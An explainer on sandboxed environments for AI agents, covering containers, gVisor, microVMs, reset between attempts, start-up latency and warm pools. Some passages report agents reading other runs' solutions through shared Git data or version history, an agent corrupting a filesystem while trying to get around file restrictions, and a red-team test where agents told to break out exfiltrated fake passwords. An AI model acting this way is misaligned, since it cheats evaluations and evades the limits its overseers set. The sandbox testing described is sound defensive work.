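# Sandboxed execution environments for AI agents

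## What is a sandboxed environment, and why does each attempt get a new one?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has a program carry it out, and reads the result. When the actions are shell commands, mouse clicks or taps on a phone screen, the agent needs a computer to act on. A sandboxed environment is an isolated computer for this purpose, usually a walled-off or simulated part of a larger machine, with its own files, programs and services. Engineers call it either a "sandbox" or an "environment". A platform creates one for a single attempt at a task, lets the agent change things inside it, scores the result, and then resets or deletes it.

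Isolating programs from one another is an old practice. *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) points out that software now requests isolated machines itself in the middle of a task, whereas an infrastructure team used to set them up ahead of time. Letting the agent work directly on somebody's real machine instead could give it access to files and services that have nothing to do with the task.

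### One task from start to finish

For example, an agent might be told to fix a small Python library whose date-reading function crashes on 29 February. There are tests for the fix, but the agent never sees them.

The environment starts from an image, which is a stored set of files. The image for this task holds a Linux system, the right version of Python, and the library's source code with the bug still in it. The platform picks a host, a physical or rented machine with spare capacity, and starts the environment there. For a job like this, it would normally start a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. The heavier option is a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel. A microVM is a VM with few simulated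 devices, designed to start fast and use little memory.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, and includes a minimal example of a request for an environment. The request specifies an image for the documentation tool Sphinx, four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. It allows downloads of Python packages but not JavaScript ones, and limits how long the environment may sit idle.

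The model usually runs outside the environment, on servers with graphics processors, and a program called the harness passes its commands into the environment and the output back. In the date task, the agent then lists the files, opens the one that reads dates, runs the existing tests, edits a few lines and runs the tests again. Each step builds on the one before, so the environment has to keep everything the agent has done so far. *TideSand* (2026) uses the word "stateful" for an environment that keeps files, processes and memory across the whole attempt. In a week's sample from DeepSeek's platform, the median container lasted 17.4 minutes, and the longest-running one percent lasted more than three hours.

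When the agent declares the job done or runs out of time, a program called an evaluator inspects the environment and scores the attempt, here by running the hidden tests. The evaluator needs access to the environment as well as the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking. Its success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. After scoring, the platform deletes the environment. To keep it, an operator can first take a snapshot, a saved state of the disk, the memory or both, from which the environment can start again. The whole attempt, from starting state to score, is called a rollout.

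### Two attempts in one folder

Suppose the operator keeps the environment instead of deleting it. The next attempt at the same task needs a computer set up the same way, so keeping this one would avoid reinstalling the packages.

Agent A goes first. It rewrites half of the date function, upgrades a package, starts a small web server to try things out, and stops with two of the twelve hidden tests still failing. Agent B then starts in the same folder with the same instructions, finds a nearly finished repair, adds the missing lines and passes. B scores higher than A, but nobody can tell whether B would have managed the job alone. A's changes could also make B fail. If one of the tests needs the network port that A's server still occupies, B fails for a reason that has nothing to do with dates. Restoring the folder from version control between the two attempts would remove A's half-written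 code, but not the upgraded package or the running server, which are outside the folder.

Sandboxes are sometimes only partly cleaned between attempts. *Scientific Agents* (2026), an evaluation of instructions for agents on scientific tasks, ran its jobs on the cloud service Modal. When Modal reused a container, it cleared only the working folder and left installed packages and temporary files in place. Agents installed packages in 90 runs. Because each job had a 35-minute limit, a later agent could have saved time by using packages an earlier one had installed. The logs contained no sign of an agent reading another run's results.

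In other cases, agents did read work from other runs. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking through the version history left by previous trials. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two runs had separate working folders but shared the database where the version-control program Git stores every saved change. An agent running on OpenAI's Codex used that database to read a competing Claude run's unfinished solution. Its instructions did not forbid this. The experimenters discarded the run and repeated it from a fresh location.

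Leftovers can do more harm than good, though, and agent B in the invented case was probably lucky. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 environments in which an earlier agent had declared its work complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave five frontier agents the original request, once from a clean start and once from the leftover state, with the same tests and the same budget. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower from the leftover state. The ranking of the agents also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash led Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but trailed it by 15.2 from the leftover state. The typical inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The agents mostly accepted it as it was, and in most failed runs exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning.

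Li and colleagues studied only one kind of leftover, work that looks finished and isn't, so their figures don't show how much a stray package would affect scores. But changing only the starting state moved scores by more than the gap between most of the agents. Even a study of leftover state needs every agent to start from the same state, so each rollout began from its own independent copy.

Even after the computer is deleted, one attempt can affect the next through outside network services, which *Planarian* (2026) counts as part of an agent's surroundings, along with local files and processes. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, demonstrated this with scripted actions and no model. Run A asked a shared service to change a value, sometimes with a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Run B then started with fresh files but used the same service. In all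 150 of the 200 pairs that had a delay, A's change arrived late and altered the value on which B's score depended. When the experimenters waited for A's change to finish, then restored and checked the service before starting B, this never happened. The demonstration shows that a reset can come too early, but the delay and the sharing were deliberate, so 150 in 200 is not an estimate of how often real benchmarks have this problem.

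Reusing an environment also makes the statistics unreliable. If an agent succeeds three times out of four, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, provided the attempts are independent. Casheekar and Tangirala note that once one attempt can alter the next, a formula like this still produces a number, but the number no longer measures what it is supposed to measure.

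Each attempt therefore usually gets a new environment. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, requires every environment to support reset (returning to the starting state of its task), because otherwise results depend on the order of the tasks. The simplest way to reset an environment is to delete it and start another from the same image, though there are faster ways. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of old-fashioned office software, starts every run in a fresh Windows virtual machine from a fixed image and discards all changes after scoring. DeepSeek, by contrast, runs short, self-contained programs in containers that it prepares beforehand and reuses, with what Huang and colleagues call best-effort cleanup. The risk is smaller for such programs because they need nothing from earlier steps, but the cleanup may still be incomplete.

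### Three uses, three sets of priorities

A developer's everyday coding agent, by contrast, needs an environment that persists between sessions, because the developer wants to keep the changes. Bhardwaj (2026), in *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on agent infrastructure at OpenAI, describes a personal Codex run of roughly three days; losing the disk halfway through would waste both the user's work and the computation behind it. For products, he puts quick starts and quick responses first, because users feel every delay directly. There is no settled standard for isolating these agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found designs that range from no isolation to containers. Some of the agents without containers rely instead on approval rules for individual tools.

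Benchmark runs, by contrast, are meant for comparison, so a slow start is acceptable but agents must all start from the same place. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends clearing all old state before each task, keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and freezing the setup on release. It cites KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, which itself left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public papers and manuals of ten agent benchmarks and found that eight had an explicit rule for resetting state or deliberately keeping it, but only three gave explicit evidence that their runs should count as separate. A single reviewer classified the documents, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that aren't publicly documented.

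Reinforcement learning made supplying new environments an industrial-scale problem. It trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that the kinds of action that earned high scores become more likely. This takes a very large number of attempts, called rollouts. A single job at DeepSeek may request up to 32,000 environments within a short window. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) calculate that one extra second per rollout adds 278 machine-hours over a million rollouts. Ten extra milliseconds per action, at 150 actions per rollout, adds 417. A contaminated environment is also worse in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns from the false score.

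### What an environment has to provide

The three uses share one list of requirements and lean on different parts of it.

| Requirement | What it means | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can change its own environment but cannot reach the host, other rollouts or the hidden answers | All three uses |
| Fast start | The first command can run soon after the request | Training, and developers who are waiting |
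| Exact reset | Every attempt at a task begins from the same files, packages, processes and services | Benchmarks and training |
| Faithful software | Real compilers, package managers, browsers and apps run unmodified | All three uses |
| High density | One host holds many environments at once | Training |
| Repeatable scoring | The same final state always gets the same score | Benchmarks and training |

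The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, requires an environment for coding tasks to support complex real toolchains, execute code correctly, and stay stable and reproducible while many copies run in parallel. Many copies can share a machine because each spends much of its time waiting for the model to produce the next action. While it waits, an environment leaves its processor idle but still takes up memory and storage.

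The software a faithful sandbox needs depends on what the agent acts on. A coding agent acts on files and a command line. A desktop agent, such as those tested on the public benchmark OSWorld, acts on whole applications through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent acts on web pages through screenshots or the page's underlying structure. A phone agent acts on a mobile operating system and its apps, mostly by touch.

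The requirements also conflict. Stronger isolation and a more complete operating system usually slow start-up and use more memory, and Huang and colleagues concluded that no single kind of environment could serve all of DeepSeek's tasks. The platform therefore offers four kinds, and the person requesting an environment must choose one. Short programs run in containers that the platform keeps ready, repository repairs in ordinary containers, security work in microVMs, and Android tasks in full virtual machines.

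## What separates an agent from the machine it runs on?

To read a disk or open a network connection, a program has to send the kernel a request called a system call, which the kernel either carries out or refuses. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how they handle these requests. The host's kernel can handle them and refuse some, a separate program can handle most of them, or the environment can have its own kernel. A fault inside an environment can do less damage when the environment depends less on the host's kernel.

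### Restricting a single process

The lightest method runs the agent's commands on the host as ordinary processes but restricts what they can do. Linux has several features for this, and tools usually combine them. Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the folder tree, the network or the list of running processes. Seccomp filters system calls, so the kernel can reject, for example, any attempt to open a connection. Landlock limits which folders a process can read or write. Bubblewrap is a program that sets up namespaces without administrator rights. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework runs a program under a written profile of what it may do.

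OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines several of these. On Linux, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex uses bubblewrap to run a command with the whole disk read-only except for the project's folders. The command gets its own list of processes. When network access is off, it also gets a network namespace that connects to nothing, not even to other programs on the same machine. If Codex quits unexpectedly, the command stops too.

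A restricted process still shares the kernel and the real disk with everything else on the machine. A mistaken command can destroy anything in the writable folders, and a kernel crash stops the whole computer. But there is no second operating system to start, so the method uses almost no extra time or memory.

Its main drawback is compatibility. The manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which also relies on bubblewrap and Seatbelt, lists programs that fail under the restrictions. Docker, the most common tool for running containers, and the file-watching program Watchman don't work. On macOS, some command-line tools written in Go can't verify secure connections. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds an exception.

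### Containers and gVisor

A container also uses namespaces and system-call filters, but it has its own files, so the agent sees the contents of the container's image instead of the host's disk. The agent can install packages as administrator or delete every file it finds without changing the host's files, provided that nobody has mounted a host folder in the container. Most Linux software runs unmodified, and a container starts quickly because the kernel is already running.

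All the containers on a machine still send their system calls to the same kernel, so a kernel bug can stop all of them at once or give a program inside one container access to the rest of the machine. Filtering system calls reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?*, the company's default filter is a general-purpose setting that blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls.

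gVisor puts another program between the container and the host. It is a kernel rewritten as an ordinary program, which intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. The host's kernel receives a much narrower range of requests, and a fault in gVisor normally stops the container that depends on it while the host keeps running. Each intercepted call takes extra time, so software that constantly opens small files slows down, and a program that needs an unusual kernel feature may not run at all. According to Pillar Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, the cloud service Modal runs more than 20,000 containers this way. Pillar also points out that the boundary is then only as good as gVisor's own code.

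### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. A program on the host called the hypervisor gives the VM a share of the processor and memory and simulates its disk and network card. If the VM's kernel crashes, only the VM stops. The VM and the host still share the hypervisor, the hardware, and any folder the operator connects to the VM.

Firecracker is a hypervisor for Linux microVMs, and it lacks some features that operators sometimes want. Huang and colleagues wanted their microVMs to use files from host folders, as their containers do, but Firecracker does not support the necessary interface. So they had to build a different storage system for microVMs, based on simulated disks.

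MicroVMs also waste memory in two ways that containers avoid. When a microVM reads its disk, the host and the microVM's own kernel may each keep a copy of the same data. And when a program inside frees memory, the microVM's kernel does not return it to the host unless configured to. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. Neither number is a hard limit, and the two kinds of environment do different work, so the fourfold gap is only a rough guide to the overhead of a separate kernel.

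QEMU can simulate a whole computer, including its screen and graphics hardware, so it can run a complete operating system such as Android. Neither containers nor Firecracker microVMs offer this in DeepSeek's setup. QEMU also uses the most computing resources of any option. For graphics-heavy programs such as browsers and games, DeepSeek gives the VM a simulated graphics card that passes the drawing work to the host.

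### How DeepSeek chooses

DeepSeek calls its four kinds of environment "backends" and has published a comparison of them, with the tasks that suit each.

| Backend | What runs | Typical tasks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | A container prepared in advance and reused | Programming-contest problems, compiling, code for graphics processors | Suits only short tasks that need nothing from earlier steps |
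| Container | A Linux container with the task's own files | Software engineering, general tool use | Shares a kernel with other containers |
| MicroVM | A Firecracker VM running Linux | Security tasks, computer use | More memory and a slower start than a container |
| Full VM | A QEMU VM with a complete operating system | Android, other off-the-shelf systems, graphics | The highest overhead of the four |

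A contest problem consists of a program, some input and an expected output, so a function call is enough. Repairing the date function from the previous section requires many steps and specific packages but needs nothing unusual from the kernel, so a container suits it. If the task were to exploit a security flaw, the agent would be running attack code on purpose, which would be risky on a kernel shared with thousands of other rollouts. A microVM uses more resources but confines the damage.

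A heavier backend isn't always a response to danger. Android tasks go to full VMs because they need Android. Desktop work can go to either microVMs or full VMs. The published table lists computer use under microVMs, while Huang and colleagues assign tasks that need a graphical interface or graphics rendering to full VMs. In practice, containers and microVMs make up most of the environments and use most of the resources.

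At DeepSeek, the "container" in the table runs inside a second boundary, a QEMU virtual machine. Neither containers nor function calls run directly on the physical machines. Untrusted code therefore interacts with the VM's kernel and network software, and if an agent crashes that kernel, the physical machine keeps running.

The outer VM does not separate the containers inside it from one another. DeepSeek limits this problem by keeping different users' environments apart, although this means packing each machine less tightly. It could also give every container its own VM, but that would bring back the extra memory use of microVMs. Containers in one large outer VM share its kernel, so they don't each need memory for their own. In DeepSeek's tests, such a VM had 192 hardware threads (the units to which an operating system assigns work) and 512 GB of memory, and one experiment started 8,192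 containers across ten machines. The microVMs in these tests ran directly on the hardware to avoid running one VM inside another.

Inside its environments, DeepSeek also uses AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files and communication channels a process can use. AppArmor stops agents from accessing the platform's own logs, even when they have administrator rights in their containers. A single environment can thus combine a light boundary around particular files with a heavy one around the whole kernel.

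### Damage without an attacker

Some of the failures at DeepSeek came from commands that any careless user might have typed. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text. Linux presents some of the kernel's internal data as files, and reading one of these triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent was practising an attack on a separate VM, but the attack commands ran in the agent's own container by mistake and crashed the kernel there.

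A third agent ran a standard program that prints the same line repeatedly until stopped. The platform was recording all output so users could fetch it later, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.

A separate kernel would have confined either crash to one environment. It would not have helped with the endless output, because the platform's own recording of it was filling the storage. That problem calls for a limit on how much a command can write. Huang and colleagues say their access rules are also no general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs.

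They don't report how often such accidents happen. But one production unit of the platform serves about three million environments a day, so a mistake that occurs once in a million environments would happen about three times a day. Deliberate rule-breaking also caused damage when an agent trying to get around the file restrictions corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down.

### The developer's own machine

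A training platform can discard a damaged environment, but a developer's laptop may hold the only copy of some files, along with passwords and access keys. A coding agent normally runs with all of the developer's permissions. Docker, which sells a product to address this risk, stresses that there is then no safeguard between the model's decision and the command that carries it out.

The simplest protection is to ask the developer for approval before each command. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls this a terrible way to work because it is slow and people soon approve requests without thinking. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page similarly justifies the isolation built into Codex by saying that the agent can do routine work inside fixed limits and only has to ask before going beyond them. The operating system enforces those limits while a command runs, regardless of the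 model's behavior.

Claude Code and Codex both restrict processes on the host. Docker Sandboxes, a separate product, can run either agent, or several others, inside a microVM. Each sandbox has its own Linux kernel, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, and Docker's *Default security posture* describes what a new sandbox permits. The three products have considerably different defaults.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
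|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation on by default | No, the user has to enable it | Yes, in the default permissions mode | Yes, for any agent started through it |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the processes they start | Built-in file operations, commands and the processes they start | The whole agent |
| Kernel | The developer's own | The developer's own | A separate one for each sandbox |
| Files it can read | Almost the whole disk | On Linux, the whole disk | The project folder, a shared store of agent skills, and the VM's own disk |
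| Files it can change | The working folder and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders, except some protected ones | The project folder and the VM's own disk |
| Network | No site allowed in advance | Off | Only destinations that a rule allows |

The two built-in sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a command run by Claude Code can open a file in the developer's photo folder but can't change it. It can also read stored credentials. Users can block access to chosen files in either tool. In Codex, the newer permission profiles that do this were still in beta, according to OpenAI's *Permissions* page.

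Claude Code also leaves more outside its sandbox. Its own tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and add-on programs run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, in most modes after the user or a second model checks it. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, whereas Codex has a native Windows sandbox. Anthropic warns that sandboxing reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary.

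Docker's product has the strongest boundary of the three, so it can give the agent the most freedom inside. The agent has administrator rights and can install software freely. It also gets a private copy of Docker for building and running containers, so tasks that fail in Claude Code's sandbox because they need Docker can work here. But the VM runs Linux, so an agent on a Mac cannot use it to build an iPhone app, which requires Apple's tools.

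The project folder is the weak point of this arrangement. By default, the agent edits the developer's real files, and a separate kernel doesn't protect a folder that both sides can write to. Some of those files run automatically later. Git can run scripts called hooks whenever the developer saves a set of changes, and a hook written by the agent would run on the host with the developer's rights. Docker advises people to review an agent's changes as they would a stranger's contribution, and to check the hooks separately because the usual list of changes doesn't show them.

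The lighter tools are stricter on this point. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing the hooks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a broader rule that makes Git's entire data folder read-only in Codex, so the agent can't even record a commit without leaving the sandbox.

Docker offers a stricter alternative called clone mode. The sandbox gets a read-only view of the project, the agent works on a private copy, and the developer fetches the finished changes. The agent cannot alter the original project, but it can still read everything in that folder, including files containing passwords that are excluded from Git.

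Docker puts the whole agent in the sandbox, whereas Willison's three prototypes leave it on the host and send only its commands and file edits to a Linux sandbox, which can access the folders the user has chosen. This prevents the agent from modifying itself or the program that runs it, and Willison finds the sandbox boundary easier to check. One prototype simulates an entire processor in software, another uses Apple's container system, and the third uses QEMU. All three take commands in the same format, so a user can swap one for another without changing agents.

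### Comparing products

Pillar Security reviewed 14 sandbox products and sorted them into four groups: containers, kernels rewritten to run as ordinary programs, microVMs, and restrictions enforced by the host's kernel. According to a summary by NHIMG, a website on machine identity security, the review concluded that every group can fail in some way and that buyers should start with the threat they face. This advice is sensible, but Pillar sells security products.

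In a comparison of sandbox engines, Vaughan (2026) reports measurements of how many system calls each product's filter allows and how many identifying details of the host a program inside can read. E2B, which uses Firecracker, allowed 55 calls and revealed no details. gVisor allowed 84 and revealed two, the amount of memory and the machine's product name. Daytona, which uses containers, had no filter and revealed ten, including the processor model, kernel version and disk serial numbers.

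The number of permitted system calls is a poor measure of a sandbox's strength by itself. The product microsandbox had no filter on these calls, yet it revealed nothing about the host's identity because it simulates the hardware that the program sees. Neither the number of permitted calls nor the amount revealed about the host shows whether a program could escape.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, describes a more direct test. The German consultancy set up an invented project with fake passwords and user data, put more fake secrets outside the project folder, and told agents running on Claude models to break out. It tested four sandboxes on six points: reading the password file, reading outside the folder, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous commands. None blocked everything, but TNG judged each better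 than no sandbox. Two were TNG's own products, so the comparison with the others isn't fully independent.

Claude Code's sandbox did well at blocking writes outside the folder but left file reads and network access open, and the agent sent the fake passwords to an outside server. Open read access is the documented default. The network result probably comes from the test settings. TNG turned off all permission prompts to test the sandbox alone, and according to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code in this mode lets commands reach unlisted sites unless the user has set a strict list. A developer who keeps the prompts on would see one before such a connection.

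Nono, an open-source tool that relies on Landlock and Seatbelt, couldn't protect an individual file inside a permitted folder on Linux. TNG's container sandbox hid the password file and restricted the network, but placed no limits on commands run inside the container. The agent had administrator rights there and deleted the container's entire filesystem, but the host was unharmed.

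## How quickly can a fresh environment be made ready?

A new environment delays an agent at several points. The platform first has to create it. The environment may then be running, but it isn't ready until the task's files, packages and services are in place. After that, every action adds a small delay. In the date-repair task, the agent would wait for the container to start, for the library and its packages to arrive, and for a fraction of a second around each command.

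Graviet and colleagues write the total delay for one rollout as a sum:

$$T_{\text{create}} + T_{\text{ready}} + \sum_{i=1}^{S} T_{\text{action},i} + T_{\text{orchestration}}$$

Here $T_{\text{create}}$ is the time to set up a new environment, and $T_{\text{ready}}$ is the time from then until the first action can run. $S$ is the number of actions in the rollout, and $T_{\text{action},i}$ is the time to carry out action $i$ and return its result. $T_{\text{orchestration}}$ is the time added by the software that coordinates the machines. The sum excludes the time spent on the model's computation and on scoring. Creation and readiness take the same time however long the rollout lasts, while action delays add up with every step. A platform that starts slowly but runs commands quickly can therefore suit long rollouts but not short ones.

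### Four kinds of host system

Graviet and colleagues ran three workloads, using identical commands, on single containers, commercial hosted sandboxes, cloud virtual machines, and containers managed by Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines. The lightest workload was a minimal command. The middle one inspected the code of attrs, a small Python library already in the environment. The heaviest downloaded a version of attrs with a known bug, inspected the code, applied a fix and ran the tests. They repeated each combination of workload and environment 100 times.

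Cold start times differed by a factor of up to 110, with hosted sandboxes the fastest and cloud virtual machines the slowest. On the heaviest workload, the gap between those two shrank to a factor of about 1.9. The paper defines a cold start as the time until the first command can run, which shouldn't depend on what the agent does later. But it attributes the smaller gap to execution time outweighing start-up time, so the figures for the heaviest workload appear to include downloading and testing too, which makes the relative difference smaller.

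For a rollout of 150 actions, the fastest system took 23.4 seconds and the slowest took 42.5. Over a million rollouts, that 19.1-second difference adds up to about 5,300 worker-hours, where a worker is a machine occupied with one rollout.

All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the category with the fastest starts. The team used fixed command sequences instead of a real agent, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the more varied commands and larger repositories of actual training. They also avoided provider-specific tuning that an operator might well use, such as copying images to the hosts in advance.

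Delays on individual actions can add up to more than the startup time. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a command that does nothing on Amazon's sandbox service for reinforcement learning and on two open-source systems. The median was 2.0 milliseconds on Amazon's Sandman, 14.3 on agent-sandbox and 203.5 on OpenSandbox. At these medians, 150 actions would add 0.3, 2.1 and 30.5 seconds of delay. Amazon had spent more effort tuning its own system, and a better OpenSandbox installation might be faster.

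### "Started" and "ready"

Companies that rent out sandboxes often quote start-up times of less than a second. In *Unpacking sandbox startup latency*, Storm and Workman (2026) of Modal explain why a customer may still wait half a minute. Modal divides start-up into separate events. "Created" means only that somebody has requested a sandbox, and "scheduled" means that it has a host. "Started" means that the container is running and accepts commands. "Ready" means that the application's own preparation has finished, so that, for example, the repository is in place and the server responds. Benchmarks usually stop timing at "started".

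On Modal, the meaning of "ready" depends on whether the customer defines a readiness probe, which is a test command or network port that Modal tries repeatedly until it responds. Without a probe, according to Modal, the "ready" event fires as soon as the sandbox has started.

Two tests by ComputeSDK, which sells a router for sandbox services, give a rough idea of the gap between starting a sandbox and having it ready for work. ComputeSDK's *Burst TTI Benchmark* launches 100 sandboxes at once and times each one until its first command succeeds. In early December 2026, the medians were 0.56 seconds for Daytona, 0.64 for Modal and 1.11 for E2B. ComputeSDK's *DAX Benchmark* runs a realistic job in a fresh sandbox: downloading the source code of the coding tool OpenCode, installing its packages and checking the code for type errors. The same three services took 42.6, 48.2 and 77.4 seconds, respectively.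 Only part of that time counts as preparation, because the type check is part of the work itself.

Start time is also a poor guide to what a sandbox can do. Miosa had the lowest median start time in the burst test, 0.07 seconds, although 8% of its launches failed. It completed none of the seven phases of the DAX test, which requires administrator rights and a package manager.

Other timings from 2026 end at different points. Weld and Adams, in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, timed Modal's rebuilt platform, while ComputeSDK's *Sandbox milestones* splits E2B's start into two steps. Goyal, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Firepool*, report on LinkedIn's environments with graphics processors (GPUs). The network company Cloudflare compares a new sandbox with one restored from a backup. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*,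 gives the time a running machine takes to save its disk, which is easy to mistake for a start-up time.

| What was timed | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal, a million sandboxes | Under 0.5 s (median) | Client's request | User's code can run | Weld and Adams |
| E2B, about 110,000 requests at once, allocation | 0.59 s (median) | Client's request | Platform confirms the sandbox exists | ComputeSDK |
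| E2B, same test, first command | 0.32 s more (median) | Confirmation | A short command succeeds | ComputeSDK |
| Amazon, image already on the host | 4.1 s (median) | Creation request | Amazon's control program in the sandbox responds | Yan and colleagues |
| Amazon, image not on the host | 17.4 s (median) | Creation request | The same | Yan and colleagues |
| LinkedIn, GPU, image already on the host | 22.1 s (median) | Creation of the environment | First instruction of the job | Goyal and colleagues |
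| Cloudflare, new sandbox | 30 s | Start of boot | Code downloaded and packages installed | Cloudflare |
| Cloudflare, from a backup | 2 s | Start of restore | Files restored | Cloudflare |
| Fly.io's Sprites | About 0.3 s | Start of checkpoint | Disk saved | Willison |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the images, hardware and load all differ, but they do show how much time a missing image adds. At Amazon, it added about 13 seconds. At LinkedIn, where images are often 10 to 30 GB, creating an environment without the image on the host took between 1.3 and 7.5 minutes on average, depending on the type of environment and the cluster.

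An environment still takes time to start once its image is available. Set-up programs that LinkedIn runs in every production environment took 14 seconds of its 22-second start, including five seconds to fetch credentials. When eight environments started together on one machine, the wait until they were ready rose from about 20 seconds to nearly 50.

Operators can set up an environment before a request arrives, save the completed setup for reuse, or avoid most of the downloading. Each approach has its own drawbacks.

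### Warm pools

A warm pool is a stock of environments that the platform prepares before anyone requests them. In the version Storm and Workman describe, a background program creates a sandbox, downloads the code, installs the packages and waits for the readiness probe to succeed. It then puts the sandbox's identifier in a queue. An incoming request takes an identifier from the queue and triggers the creation of a replacement, so the customer waits only for the handover.

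Environments warmed in advance have to match the requests that arrive. Amazon keeps separate warm environments for each task image. This can work because a training run there used only 24 to 88 images, and in one group of runs about 80% of requests for an image came less than ten seconds after the previous request for the same image. LinkedIn builds all environments for one type of hardware from a shared base image and adds a job's code when the job arrives, which takes about 0.4 seconds for a few megabytes. Graviet and colleagues suggest keeping environments at several stages of preparation and sending each rollout to the one that needs the least further work.

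Over a 14-hour peak period, LinkedIn's platform, Firepool, served 94.7% of 3,206 requests without creating a new environment. An existing environment isn't necessarily fresh, however, because Firepool can return a used one to the same caller. It first kills the old processes and empties certain folders, but it leaves the caller's installed packages in place. Files from one session can also reach one job of the next session. Reuse is efficient for a developer running related jobs, but the leftovers can distort a benchmark. A caller who needs a clean environment has to request a single-use one.

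The main drawback of keeping environments ready in advance is that they sit idle, which is especially wasteful when each one holds a GPU. Firepool's operators set a minimum and maximum number of ready environments and a time limit for idle ones. Firepool can also place up to three standby environments on a GPU that is already running a job. They use none of the GPU's memory while they wait, and one takes over when the job ends. In cases where the next job couldn't reuse the old environment, this cut the wait from 51 seconds to 0.94 seconds.

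Yan and colleagues compared three pairs of training runs in which one run of each pair used a warm pool for the environments where tests graded the agents' work. The pool cut the typical wait for a grading environment from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. Runs with a pool reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours, mostly for environments that sat idle. After the first step, their training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. Three pairs are too few to rule out a modest speed-up, but Amazon creates environments on demand by default.

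A likely reason for the weak effect is that Amazon's training doesn't stop for one slow environment, because the model learns from finished rollouts while others continue. When Yan and colleagues traced which rollouts the learner was waiting for, obtaining the agents' own environments accounted for at most 0.9% of the time per training step. The 5,300 worker-hours from the Daytona study are therefore paid machine time, but they don't translate directly into slower training. Their cost may also be relatively small, since Amazon put the cost of its sandboxes at 1.7 to 4.0% of its GPU costs in three groups of runs.

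Amazon's pool kept unused environments for 35 minutes. A shorter limit would make the pool cheaper. Replays of recorded requests suggested that a five-minute limit would roughly halve the idle time, and that the pool would still have an environment ready for at least 94.5% of requests.

### Restoring a prepared memory snapshot

A snapshot, which platforms also use to return to an earlier point within a task, can replace the normal start. The operator starts one environment, loads the packages and services that later tasks will need, and pauses it. The platform then saves the environment's memory and processor state. Each new environment loads this state and continues from the pause, with the programs already running.

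Snapshots help Python code because loading a package is slow even when its files are on the disk. Importing the machine-learning library PyTorch takes 26,000 system calls, according to Modal. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed PyTorch and two other packages. Loading one took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds from ordinary source files and 1.00 to 2.80 seconds from files compiled in advance. Restoring a snapshot with the package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

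Larger snapshots take longer to restore. In measurements of 50 snapshots, restoring one took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 200 MB snapshot would take about 0.94 seconds. A single snapshot with every popular package would therefore be slow for everybody. A separate snapshot for each combination of packages would restore quickly, but covering the scripts in the experiments would take 1,308 snapshots and 279 GB of storage.

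The Readie system keeps a small set of snapshots. For each script, it estimates the time to restore each snapshot plus the time to load any packages that snapshot lacks, then picks the snapshot with the lowest total. With 33 snapshots and 15 GB of storage, preparing an environment took 0.77 seconds on average. Loading the packages from one large shared image took about 4.9 seconds, and installing them from scratch took about 17 seconds. On scripts generated without knowledge of the planning data, Readie's average rose to 1.86 seconds, and one script in twenty took more than seven seconds.

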